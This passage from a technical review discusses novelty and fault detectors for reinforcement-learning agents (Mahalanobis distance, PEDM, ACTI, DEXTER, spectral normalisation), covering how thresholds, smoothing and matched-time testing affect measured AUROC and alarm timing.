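- A Mahalanobis distance can respond strongly to a small *increase* in a quiet feature, as with the green background.

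The Pong experiments described earlier also fit the hypothesis poorly. Stronger blur and pixelation remove familiar detail, yet they made novelty harder for ensembles to detect. The hypothesis may hold for detectors that measure how strongly a network recognises something, but not for those that measure disagreement between predictions.

### When an alarm about a harmless change is correct

Whether the alarm on the green background is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. *DEEDEE* (2025), which presents a lightweight detector for reinforcement learning, defines an out-of-distribution environment as one that produces experiences outside those seen in training. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also counts states that the agent met too rarely in training as out-of-distribution. Under either definition, the alarm is correct if the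 agent trained only on black backgrounds.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues describe detection as recognizing when observations or transitions depart from the assumptions behind the agent's training, and also as recognizing when the agent can no longer assume that it is competent. A harmless green background meets only the first condition.

The ranking of two monitors can depend on whether a change in appearance that doesn't affect the task counts as novel. Suppose a test has 100 ordinary episodes, 100 with a green background and 100 with a paddle half as wide, and the agent fails only with the narrow paddle. Both monitors flag 5 ordinary episodes and every narrow-paddle episode, but the first also flags all the green episodes, while the second flags only 5 of them. The first monitor ranks higher only if the green episodes count as novel.

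| | Monitor that responds to colour | Monitor that ignores colour |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim: report any departure from training** | | |
| Departures detected | 200 of 200 | 105 of 200 |
| False alarms | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| **Aim: predict failure** | | |
| Failures detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 105 of 200 | 10 of 200 |

One reason to report every change is that nobody knows in advance which ones are harmless. Most people would probably have expected a barely visible video behind a robot to be harmless, but it halved the scores of the agents that Stone and colleagues tested. The drawback is unnecessary alarms. In their work on transitions, Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can shut a system down for no reason or lead its operators to ignore alerts, while missed alarms can let dangerous operation continue.

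A developer can respond differently to alarms about unfamiliar appearance and alarms about likely failure. Recording an unfamiliar background for later inspection takes little effort, so a monitor that responds to colour may be good enough. Stopping a robot is much more disruptive, and before relying on the same monitor to do it, the developer would need to check how often the agent fails when the monitor raises an alarm.

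## Changed dynamics, thresholds and fair tests

A new background changes the agent's observations immediately, but a change in how the environment responds to actions may leave each observation familiar. Suppose a security robot patrols a circular corridor with ten doors and observes only the nearest door. It normally moves clockwise by one door per step, until a wiring fault reverses its motor. The robot still passes every door equally often, so its observations and features have the same distributions as before, and any novelty score calculated from one observation at a time has an AUROC of 0.5. A monitor that compared consecutive observations could detect the fault at the first step, because the robot had never gone from door 5 to door 4.

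Most changes in dynamics eventually lead the agent to unusual states, but this can take a while. Suppose a faulty engine adds 0.01 to a moon lander's sideways speed at every step, and this speed normally has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the agent doesn't correct for the fault, the speed will have shifted by two standard deviations after 40 steps. A model that normally predicts the next speed with an error of about 0.002 would be off by five times that amount after a single step.

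The agent's own corrections can permanently hide the fault from a monitor that examines single observations. If the agent cancels a tenth of the accumulated error at each step, the error levels off at 0.1, or half a standard deviation, which may never trigger an alarm. Missing the fault is harmless if the task is going well, but the agent may be close to the limit of what it can correct.

Value uncertainty has the same weakness. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* distinguishes unfamiliar states from changed transition rules, and points out that value uncertainty can be low in a familiar state even when what happens next would have been very improbable in training. The agents in the altered-physics tests of dropout described earlier failed at the task, so they may have reached states that were themselves unusual.

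### Stacked frames and memory

An agent that receives the last few frames together may be able to detect some changes in motion. If the ball in Breakout is normally at heights 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four consecutive frames, heights of 10, 12, 15 and 19 would show that it is accelerating. The features could reflect this if training has kept the information.

A stack of frames usually doesn't include the agent's actions, so a paddle that doesn't respond to a command to move left looks the same as one that was commanded to stay. Delays are also hard to detect. If every frame arrives three steps late, the agent receives frames 94 to 97 instead of 97 to 100, which is still an ordinary stack.

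A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_{t−1})

Here h_t is the memory at step t, and F is the function the network learns. Because the previous action is one of the inputs, the memory could in principle record that an action didn't have its usual effect. But if the motor always responded normally in training, learning to compare commands with results wouldn't have improved the agent's performance. If the motor's strength varied in training, estimating it would have helped the agent, so the memory would be more likely to reflect a new strength.

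### Scores that rise without a fault

A monitor that runs throughout an episode can appear to detect a fault when it is only responding to elapsed time. Mittag and colleagues demonstrated this in OOD-RL-Bench with a single agent, a deep Q-network (DQN, a common kind of value network) trained to land on the moon. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166.

Comparing a detector's scores before and after step 166 cannot alone show that it detects a fault. A detector that simply outputs the step number would have an AUROC of 1 even without a fault, because every later score is higher than every earlier one.

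One of the eight detectors in the benchmark measured how quickly stretches of an episode that start out similar diverge. It averaged an AUROC of 0.90 in the obvious test. When Mittag and colleagues gave it fault-free episodes and pretended that a fault had begun at step 166, it still reached 0.81.

*Matched-time* testing removes this artefact. For each episode with a fault, the tester records a clean episode with the same random seed, then compares the two scores at the same step. For example, a score from step 300 of the faulty episode counts as a success only if it is higher than the score from step 300 of the clean one. Under this test, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The AUROC of the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM) fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. PEDM uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the smallest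 prediction error among them.

An agent's features can cause the same problem because many of them change as an episode progresses. A critic's features may follow the reward still to come, and a Breakout agent's may follow the number of bricks left. Suppose one feature falls steadily from 1 to 0 during every episode, and the novelty score is its squared distance from its mean of 0.5. The score is then high at the start and end of the episode and low in the middle. With the same detector and the same fault-free episodes, the AUROC is 0.25 if the tester pretends that a fault begins a third of the way through, and 0.75 if the pretend fault begins two thirds of the way through.

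Matched-time testing can only be used to evaluate detectors, because a deployed agent has no parallel normal run for comparison. The closest equivalent in deployment is to subtract the average normal score at each time step from the detector's score. This works if episodes progress at a similar pace, but it could work badly in Breakout, where a good player might have five bricks left at step 300 while a poor player has forty.

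### Which faults the detectors found

The benchmark included nine faults, with 20 episodes for each. The best detectors were almost perfect when Mittag and colleagues added noise to the lander's readings, blanked some out or shuffled them over time. Results for the other six faults varied more.

| Fault | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift in all readings | kernel density | 0.997 |
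| Each change in state becomes 2.2 times as large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Engine control sticks on an old command | kernel density | 0.919 |
| Changes in state grow gradually to 2.2 times their size | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Physics changes only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

Kernel density scores each state separately, yet it did best on the stuck engine control. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault quickly pushes the lander into unusual states. The detector therefore responds to those states rather than to the fault itself. Detection also depends heavily on how much the dynamics change. When each change in state was only 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608.

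The result for late readings needs some care because Mittag and colleagues delayed the recorded readings after the episode had finished, so the agent had acted on the correct ones. A real delay would also affect the agent's actions, and could lead it to crash or drift into states that are easier to recognise.

#### Six environments and fifteen detectors

In a follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments: the moon landing, Acrobot, a small version of Breakout, and three simulated walking or running robots. They trained ten agents for each environment. Their new detector, *action-conditioned transition irreversibility* (ACTI), uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state. The detector compares how likely each network finds a transition:

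i_t = log q_forward(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_backward(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

It then measures how many standard deviations i_t lies from its normal mean for that step and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The subtraction was meant to cancel the difficulty that both networks share, so that transitions that are just hard to predict would not set off the alarm.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.827 for a Mahalanobis distance. But before testing any detector, Mittag and colleagues removed faults whose effect they couldn't control properly in a given environment, and these averages cover only the four faults that remained in all six environments. Three are corrupted observations (noise, blanked readings and a sudden shift), and the fourth is the stuck control. The averages therefore include no delays or direct changes to the physics.

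The gap between the two methods is often larger on the faults that passed in only some environments.

| Environment and fault | Mahalanobis distance | ACTI |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, late readings | 0.504 | about 0.68 |
| Moon landing, larger changes in state | 0.545 | 0.805 |
| Acrobot, larger changes in state | 0.537 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot, physics changes for one action | 0.501 | 0.630 |
| Breakout, late observations | 0.482 | 0.680 |
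| Breakout, physics changes for one action | 0.419 | 0.894 |
| Breakout, changes in state grow gradually | 0.769 | 0.808 |

The Breakout observations each contained four stacked frames, but the Mahalanobis distance still couldn't detect the delay. Its score of 0.419 is below chance, so the altered game tended to look more normal than the clean one. The last row shows that a distance on single observations can detect altered dynamics fairly well when they lead to unusual screens.

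The headline comparison slightly overstates the benefit of examining transitions, because ACTI also uses smoothing and a separate baseline for each step. A fairer comparison is with a version of the Mahalanobis distance that includes both and adds the action to the state. That version reached 0.862, so most of ACTI's lead remains.

The backward network made no measurable difference to the AUROC. A version with only the forward network raised alarms slightly sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Including the action improved the AUROC by only 0.010, probably because the agents nearly always took the same action in a given state. In an early trial with one agent and no matched-time testing, the improvement had appeared to be 0.09.

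In the study, kernel density scored 0.715 across the four main faults, lower than the Mahalanobis distance, although it had scored slightly higher in the earlier comparison on three difficult faults.

#### What this means for an agent's features

None of the fifteen detectors uses the agent's features, and neither do the detectors in OOD-RL-Bench. Most receive the state or recent sequences of states, and some also receive the action. For Breakout, a fixed random projection first turns each stack of frames into 128 numbers. Mittag and colleagues chose this projection before collecting any data, so it reflects nothing the agent learned.

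The results on delays should still apply to internal features. Every late observation in these tests is one the agent received up to ten steps earlier, so both the observation and its features are ordinary. The results on altered physics are harder to apply. When the agent reaches an unusual state, its features might amplify or discard what is unusual, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

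### Noise that persists

Many tests add fresh random noise at each step, but dust on a camera lens causes much the same error in every frame. To test whether detectors could recognise a shift to persistent noise, Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with independent noise. Partway through an episode, they then made the noise correlated over time without changing its strength.

In their simplest test, the observation is a constant plus noise. A model trained with independent noise can do no better than predict the constant, so its error is the noise. Because this error is the same size before and after the change, the model's score should have an AUROC of 0.5. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 in the two versions of this test. A score calculated from the features of single observations would also have an AUROC of 0.5, because the change doesn't alter the distribution of individual observations.

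A window of ten observations contains much more information. Independent noise changes sign between consecutive steps about half the time, so the window should contain four or five changes. If the correlation between steps is 0.95, Gaussian noise changes sign only about 10% of the time, so the window should contain about one.

Nasvytis and colleagues built a detector called DEXTER on this principle. It calculates many statistics from the last ten observations, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between steps. An *isolation forest* then repeatedly splits the normal data at random values. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 in the simplest test. In the tests that added persistent noise to the agent's observations or to the environment's state, it did best in 28 of 30 settings, while PEDM averaged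 0.59 and 0.57.

These tests compare scores from before and after the change within an episode, so a detector could benefit from drift. In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues found no sign of this when they ran DEXTER on clean episodes, which makes drift a less likely explanation for DEXTER's lead.

The order reversed for severe faults without persistent noise. In CartPole, PEDM scored 1.0 and DEXTER 0.56 when a strong force acted on the cart, but DEXTER led by 0.72 to 0.59 when the force was weak. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. DEXTER is also slow. In the follow-up study it took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the environment, while an agent that acts fifteen times a second has only 67 milliseconds for each step.

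### From scores to alarms

A threshold that flags 5% of normal steps produces an average of 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode. The 95% chi-squared threshold described earlier would do this even if all its assumptions held. Flagging only 0.1% of normal steps reduces the average to 0.5, but if false alarms at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one in an episode is still 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the threshold would have to flag only about one normal step in 10,000.

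Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If each score stayed the same for ten steps, a 500-step episode would have only 50 separate chances for an error. The chance of any false alarm at the 0.1% threshold would then fall to about 5%, although the average number of flagged steps would still be 0.5.

#### One threshold for the whole episode

Developers can avoid modeling this similarity by setting the threshold from whole episodes. They run the agent for n normal episodes, take the highest score in each, and use the largest of these as the threshold. If the next normal episode is interchangeable with the others, each of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm in the new episode is at most 1/(n + 1). Nineteen episodes are enough for a 5% limit, and 99 for 1%.

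A strict threshold delays the alarm, though. OOD-RL-Bench set PEDM's threshold at the highest score from held-out normal steps. PEDM ranked faulty steps best overall, but its first alarm came 272 steps after the fault on average, with only 334 steps remaining in the episode. PEDM never raised an alarm when the physics changed only for the main engine.

The follow-up study used looser thresholds that flagged about 5% of clean steps. On average, PEDM took 12.5 steps to detect a fault, ACTI 11.1 and the Mahalanobis distance 53.1. The study tested a different set of faults, but the looser threshold probably accounts for much of PEDM's improvement. The figures are also less impressive given that a monitor raising alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps.

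#### Smoothing

Averaging the score over recent steps makes a lasting fault easier to separate from ordinary variation. If normal scores are independent, the average of 20 scores has a standard deviation √20, or about 4.5, times smaller than that of a single score. A fault that raises every score by one standard deviation therefore raises the average by about 4.5 of the average's own standard deviations, once all 20 scores come from after the fault began.

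But the average takes time to rise. With a threshold of three of the smaller standard deviations, the fault in this example would trigger the alarm after about 14 steps. A fault that lasted only one step and raised the score by five standard deviations would raise the average by 1.1 of the smaller ones, so the monitor would probably miss it. In the follow-up study, increasing ACTI's window from 1 step to 20 at medium severity raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but also raised its delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2.

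DEXTER+C, a version of DEXTER, adds up evidence without a fixed window. At each step, it adds the difference between the current score and the normal average to a running total, which it resets to zero if negative. If the normal average is 2 and a fault raises the average to 2.5, the total grows by about 0.5 per step and reaches a threshold of 10 after about 20 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold from the highest total in each normal episode, aiming for false alarms in 1% of episodes. A score that drifts upwards in normal episodes would also raise the total, so the threshold would have to be higher and real alarms would come later.

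#### After the agent changes

A monitor built on features needs a new reference set whenever the agent's network changes. Suppose retraining swaps two hidden units and their connections, which leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. If both units had a mean activation of zero, and their variances were 4 and 0.01, an ordinary activation of 2 in the first unit now appears in the second unit's position. Its contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed with the old reference set, rises from 1 to 400.

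Monitors that read states may also need refitting because a new policy can visit different states. Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector separately to each agent. They used 30 clean episodes to fit each detector, 20 to measure its normal scores at each step and 20 to set the threshold. They did not test detectors fitted to one policy on another policy.

### Alarms in time to prevent harm

Even a well-chosen threshold improves safety only if the alarm comes early enough to act on. Haider and colleagues examined this with the robot arm described earlier, which had to move a box that might be too large, too heavy or otherwise different from the one in training. They compared a nearest-neighbour detector on raw states, a recurrent network that predicted several steps ahead, and PEDM. All three distinguished altered tasks from the original with an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90.

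They then replayed every episode that included a dangerous drop, working back from the drop one step at a time until they found the latest moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented it. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before that moment. In episodes without a dangerous drop, any alarm counted as false, even though the task had changed.

The table converts the published rates for PEDM, the best of the three, back into numbers of episodes.

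| Change | Dangerous drops | Preventable | Alarm in time | Episodes without a drop | Alarm anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 51 | 48 | 47 |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 13 | 70 | 39 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 29 | 64 | 63 |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9 | 88 | 46 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 198 | 151 | 122 | 302 | 227 |

Freezing the arm at each alarm would have cut dangerous drops from 198 to about 76, but it would also have interrupted three quarters of the 302 episodes that had no dangerous drop. Never moving the arm at all would have cut dangerous drops to about 47 and interrupted all 302 of those episodes.

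How much those interruptions matter depends on whether the box was larger or heavier. The agent rarely delivered the larger box, so stopping it early would have prevented few deliveries. It usually delivered the heavier one, so many of the 39 unnecessary alarms must have come in episodes that would have succeeded.

The difference between single states and transitions also matters most for the heavier box. The arm had to freeze an average of about 19 steps before the drop. The nearest-neighbour detector gave a timely alarm in 3 of the 30 dangerous episodes and PEDM in 13, although their AUROCs for this change were almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.78.

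## Choosing or training features that keep more

If an agent's penultimate-layer features do not capture important changes, developers can read another part of the network, train the network differently, or use a separate network for the monitor. Only some of the experiments on these remedies tested novelty detection. The others measured how well agents performed in new conditions or how much information their features held.

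| Remedy | What the main experiments tested | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Read an earlier layer or the critic | game-playing agents | information in the features, reward with an expert's help |
| Add a training objective | game-playing agents, simulated robots | return, information in the features |
| Keep different inputs apart | image and text classifiers | novelty detection |
| Score a separate encoder | a simulated particle accelerator, robot policies trained by imitation | novelty scores, failure detection |

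### Reading earlier layers or the critic

An earlier layer holds at least as much information about the observation as any layer computed from it. Using the earlier layer requires a new reference set but no retraining of the network.

Hilton and colleagues found a coin pattern in a middle layer of their CoinRun agent, which is a reason to try features that keep more information. But extra information can also make a novelty score worse. In the moved-coin test, Deep SVDD did worse with raw images than with penultimate-layer features, although the images contain all the information in those features.

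Earlier layers are also larger. In a common Atari network, the last convolutional layer outputs 64 numbers at each of 49 positions on the screen, or 3,136 numbers. A covariance matrix for them has about 4.9 million distinct entries, compared with 131,328 for 512 features. Averaging each of the 64 numbers over the 49 positions leaves only 64 features, but a coin then produces the same averages wherever it is on the screen.

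How a monitor combines positions affects which changes it detects. Suppose a coin shifts one unit by five standard deviations at one position, while a new background shifts the same unit by one standard deviation at all 49. If the positions are independent, the squared Mahalanobis distance increases by 25 for the coin and 49 for the background. A score that used only the most unusual position would usually rank the coin higher.

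A monitor could instead use the critic's features when the critic has its own network, since a PPO critic's features hold more information about the level than the actor's. Some of that information concerns the background, as in the two Ninja levels, so a critic-based monitor might raise more false alarms when the scenery changes harmlessly. Developers would also have to keep running the critic after training, even though the agent needs only the actor to choose actions.

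### Adding a training objective

Reward gives the network no direct reason to keep information that doesn't help it choose actions or predict return. Developers can supply other reasons by adding terms to the training loss:

total loss = L_RL + α × ‖D(f(s_t)) − s_t‖² + β × ‖P(f(s_t), a_t) − f(s_{t+1})‖² + δ × L_con

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and α, β and δ set the weight of each addition. D is a decoder that tries to redraw the screen from the features. P predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The contrastive loss, L_con, compares a screen s with an altered copy s⁺, such as the same screen shifted by a few pixels, and with other screens:

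L_con = −ln [exp(f(s) · f(s⁺)) / Σ_j exp(f(s) · f(s_j))]

The sum runs over the altered copy and the other screens. If the copy and two other screens each have a product of 3 with the original, the loss is 1.10. If the other two screens' products fall to 0, the loss drops to about 0.09. Training therefore pulls the features of a screen and its copy together and pushes those of other screens away.

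| Term | What the features have to keep | What they can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | whatever affects the action or the predicted return | everything else |
| Reconstruction | whatever varies over many pixels | small objects, such as the ball |
| Next-state prediction | whatever helps to predict the next features | anything that the next features also omit |
| Contrastive learning | whatever distinguishes one screen from another | whatever the alterations change |

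Reconstruction can omit the ball because its loss weights every pixel equally. On a screen of 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, leaving out a white ball of four pixels adds 4 to the squared error. Drawing the whole background 0.05 too bright adds about 17.6. A network with limited capacity may therefore reduce its loss more by matching the background than by drawing the ball.

The next-state term has a trivial solution. If f(s) is zero for every screen, P can predict the next features perfectly by always outputting zero. The other terms discourage this, and predicting the next screen instead of the next features would rule it out.

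None of the additions forces the features to encode something that never varied in training. If every background was black, the decoder can draw black without any information from f(s), and the background doesn't help to distinguish one screen from another. Reconstruction also might not separate the coin from the end wall in CoinRun, because the two always appeared together and the decoder could draw both from a single "end of level" feature.

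The decoder can still help as part of the monitor. If the features ignore a new green background, the decoder draws a black one, and the difference between the drawing and the real screen reveals the change. The identical-features argument doesn't apply to this *reconstruction error*, because it is computed from the observation as well as f(s). But it weights every pixel equally, so a faint change of background can add more error than a misplaced ball.

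The results on agents don't show how much these terms improve novelty detection. The comparison of reconstruction with bisimulation described earlier measured return, and the comparison of phasic policy gradient with PPO measured level information, but neither computed a novelty score. Adding a term also means retraining the agent and choosing a weight, and too high a weight could reduce the return.

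### Keeping different inputs apart

*Feature collapse* occurs when a network gives very different inputs the same or nearly the same features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that the training objective can encourage it in deep kernel learning, which applies a Gaussian process to a network's features. Once the model fits its data, the rest of the loss is the logarithm of a determinant that shrinks as the training examples' features become more alike.

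For two examples with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². Its logarithm is 0.19 if the examples are completely different (k = 0) and −1.56 if they have identical features (k = 1), so this term in the loss pushes training towards merging them. A novel input that differs from the training data only in a direction that training has collapsed will then have features close to those of familiar examples. The loss for an agent trained only on reward has no such term, but nothing in it prevents a similar collapse.

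#### A bound on both sides

One way to prevent collapse is to require that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs:

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two inputs, h is the part of the network that computes the features, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a very large change in the features.

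*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) obtains such a bound from *residual blocks*, which add a correction g(x) to their input x, giving h(x) = x + g(x). The bound holds if, for any two inputs, the distance between their corrections is at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1.

1. The two inputs start ‖x − x′‖ apart.
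2. The corrections can cancel at most α × ‖x − x′‖ of that distance.
3. The outputs are therefore at least (1 − α) × ‖x − x′‖ apart, and by the same reasoning at most (1 + α) × ‖x − x′‖.

*Spectral normalisation* keeps α small. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit. For example, if the factor is 4 and the limit is 0.8, it multiplies every weight in the matrix by 0.2.

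The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the features keep at least 35% of the original distance. With α = 0.5, they might keep only 0.1% in the worst case, though a real network may keep much more.

In practice, the limit is often too loose for the proof to apply. Any limit of 1 or more permits g(x) = −x, which makes h(x) zero for every input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. They also found that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so they limited that step too.

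They describe two other ways to enforce the bound. A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to implement but makes training sensitive to the penalty's weight. A reversible network can guarantee the bound, but it needs much more memory and can be hard to train.

#### Results on images and text

Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output layer, and they tested each part separately. In one test, a language model sorted requests to a chatbot that supported 150 services, and they used its uncertainty to detect requests for anything else. These are the AUROCs.

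| Output layer | Without spectral normalisation | With spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.897 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process | 0.941 | 0.969 |

Spectral normalisation improved results with both output layers, by 0.025 and 0.028. On images, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per example, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

The gains in the 2021 experiments look far larger, but the models with the distance constraint also used a different network architecture. The task was to separate photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. With both changes, one version of deep kernel learning improved from an AUROC of 0.498 to 0.959, and another from 0.876 to 0.958. An ordinary classifier with the new architecture and no constraint reached 0.932, so the architecture may account for much of the improvement.

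A more recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods. It adds that SNGP doesn't capture uncertainty across the solutions that separate training runs might find, which an ensemble can partly measure.

SNGP may also underestimate uncertainty when it is trained on large amounts of data. In a small example, van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that its uncertainty in a region without data was wide after 1,000 training examples but very narrow after a million. Agents often train for hundreds of millions of steps. The problem comes from the way SNGP approximates the Gaussian process, so a Mahalanobis distance on the same features would avoid it.

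#### Why agents may be harder

Both papers tested classifiers and prediction models rather than agents. The closest result on agents comes from Charpentier and colleagues, who found that deep kernel learning detected states made of random noise very well. They compared methods of estimating uncertainty, but did not compare networks with and without a distance bound.

When an agent receives images, preserving distances between inputs can bring back the weakness of comparing raw screens. If a four-pixel ball in Breakout moves so that eight pixels change by 1, the two screens are √8, or about 2.8, apart. If the whole background brightens by 0.1, they are 8.4 apart. The lower bound therefore guarantees three times as much separation between features for the change in background as for the ball's movement. Limiting the weights directly controls only ordinary distances between lists of numbers,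 such as pixel values, although Liu and colleagues expect the two-sided bound to preserve meaningful differences instead.

The bound also can't hold for every possible image. Four stacked Breakout frames contain 28,224 numbers, and no continuous function can map all such stacks to 512 features without giving some different stacks the same features. The bound might hold for the much smaller set of realistic screens, but a monitor also has to handle screens outside that set.

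### Scoring a separate encoder

A separate encoder leaves the agent unchanged, and its features don't depend on what the agent needed to learn. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* applies one to a simulated particle accelerator. The agent, trained with DDPG, sets the strengths of 22 magnets that keep a beam narrow and smooth. It observes the beam's width and slope in two directions, each at 4,000 points along the beamline.

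The second controller uses *extremum seeking*, which adjusts the magnets according to measured beam quality, without a model of the accelerator. It can adapt when the accelerator changes, but it is slower with 22 magnets and may settle on a poor setting. For this reason, it starts from the setting the agent recommends.

The monitor is a *variational autoencoder*, which compresses each beam profile into three numbers and reconstructs the profile from them. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a small penalty when the distribution of those numbers departs from a standard Gaussian. The training profiles came from randomly changing the magnet strengths around one expert-tuned setting. These profiles may not match the situations the agent met in training, so the monitor could classify a profile as novel even if the agent had trained on similar ones.

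With an assumed mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a code (z₁, z₂, z₃) is simply

d² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃².

The agent controls the magnets while d² is at or below a threshold, and extremum seeking takes over when d² exceeds it. The threshold comes from the distances of normal profiles.

To test the encoder, the researchers gradually moved one magnet by up to a metre, which never happened in training. The beam developed sharp bends and wide swings. In plots of the three-number codes, 128 beam profiles produced as the magnet moved formed a path leading out of the cluster of 8,192 normal ones, and both the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error rose along that path. The encoder never received the magnet's position, so the change was detectable from the beam profile alone.

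Those plots don't show how reliable the switch would be. The plotted distances are roughly 2 to 4 in the centre of the normal cloud and 5 to 6 for the largest magnet movements. If these are squared distances and the normal codes are standard Gaussian, 11% to 17% of normal profiles would score as high as the largest movements, and a threshold set to accept 95% of normal profiles (7.81) would miss those movements. If they are plain distances, the separation is much better, but 2 to 4 is surprisingly high for the centre of a standard Gaussian cloud.

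The paper reports no detection rates and leaves broader tests of the complete controller to future work. The reward depends on the same beam profile that the encoder receives, so it would also be useful to compare the encoder with a simpler rule that switches whenever measured beam quality falls. The encoder would be worth its extra computation if it gave an earlier or more reliable warning than this rule.

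*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) compared Mahalanobis scores from a box-closing policy's own encoder with scores from two general-purpose image encoders, CLIP and ResNet. Their overall accuracies at predicting failure were 78%, 79% and 79%, respectively, and all three flagged every successful run with unfamiliar boxes. The policies learned by imitation, and their encoder took three-dimensional point clouds as input while the other two took images, so the similar results don't isolate the effect of training for control.

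### More detections, more false alarms

Features that keep more information let a monitor detect more task-relevant shifts, but also more harmless ones. The table illustrates this with invented counts of how many episodes, out of 100 of each kind, trigger an alarm from each of three Breakout monitors.

| Condition | Actor's last layer | Earlier layer | Separate image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 5 | 5 | 5 |
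| Narrower paddle, agent fails | 40 | 80 | 95 |
| Obstacle in the ball's path, agent fails | 10 | 60 | 95 |
| New background, agent plays normally | 10 | 55 | 95 |
| New score display, agent plays normally | 5 | 40 | 90 |

The separate encoder catches 190 of the 200 failures, compared with 50 for the actor's last layer. But it also raises alarms in 185 of the 200 harmless altered episodes, compared with 15 for the last layer. Raising the encoder's threshold may not help, because the new background could score as high as the obstacle.

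Someone therefore has to specify which changes matter. One way is to include harmless variation in the reference set. In the earlier three-feature example, a green background added 0.5 to a quiet feature and about 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If half the reference screens had green backgrounds, that feature's variance would rise from 0.0025 to 0.065, and a green background would add only about 1 to the squared distance. The agent needs no retraining, but the monitor becomes less sensitive to any hazard that changes the same feature.

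Another way is to require a second sign of trouble. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines a novelty score from the policy's frozen encoder with a measure of how widely the policy's sampled actions vary. It tested the combination on five robot tasks with imitation-trained policies. With one type of threshold, raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold caught every failure but interrupted 95% of successful runs. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds caught 91% of failures and interrupted 35% of successful runs.

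This second condition assumes that the agent's actions become uncertain when it is about to fail at the task. In CoinRun, the agent's confidence hardly changed when the coin moved, so requiring uncertain actions could suppress a correct alarm from features that did register the coin.
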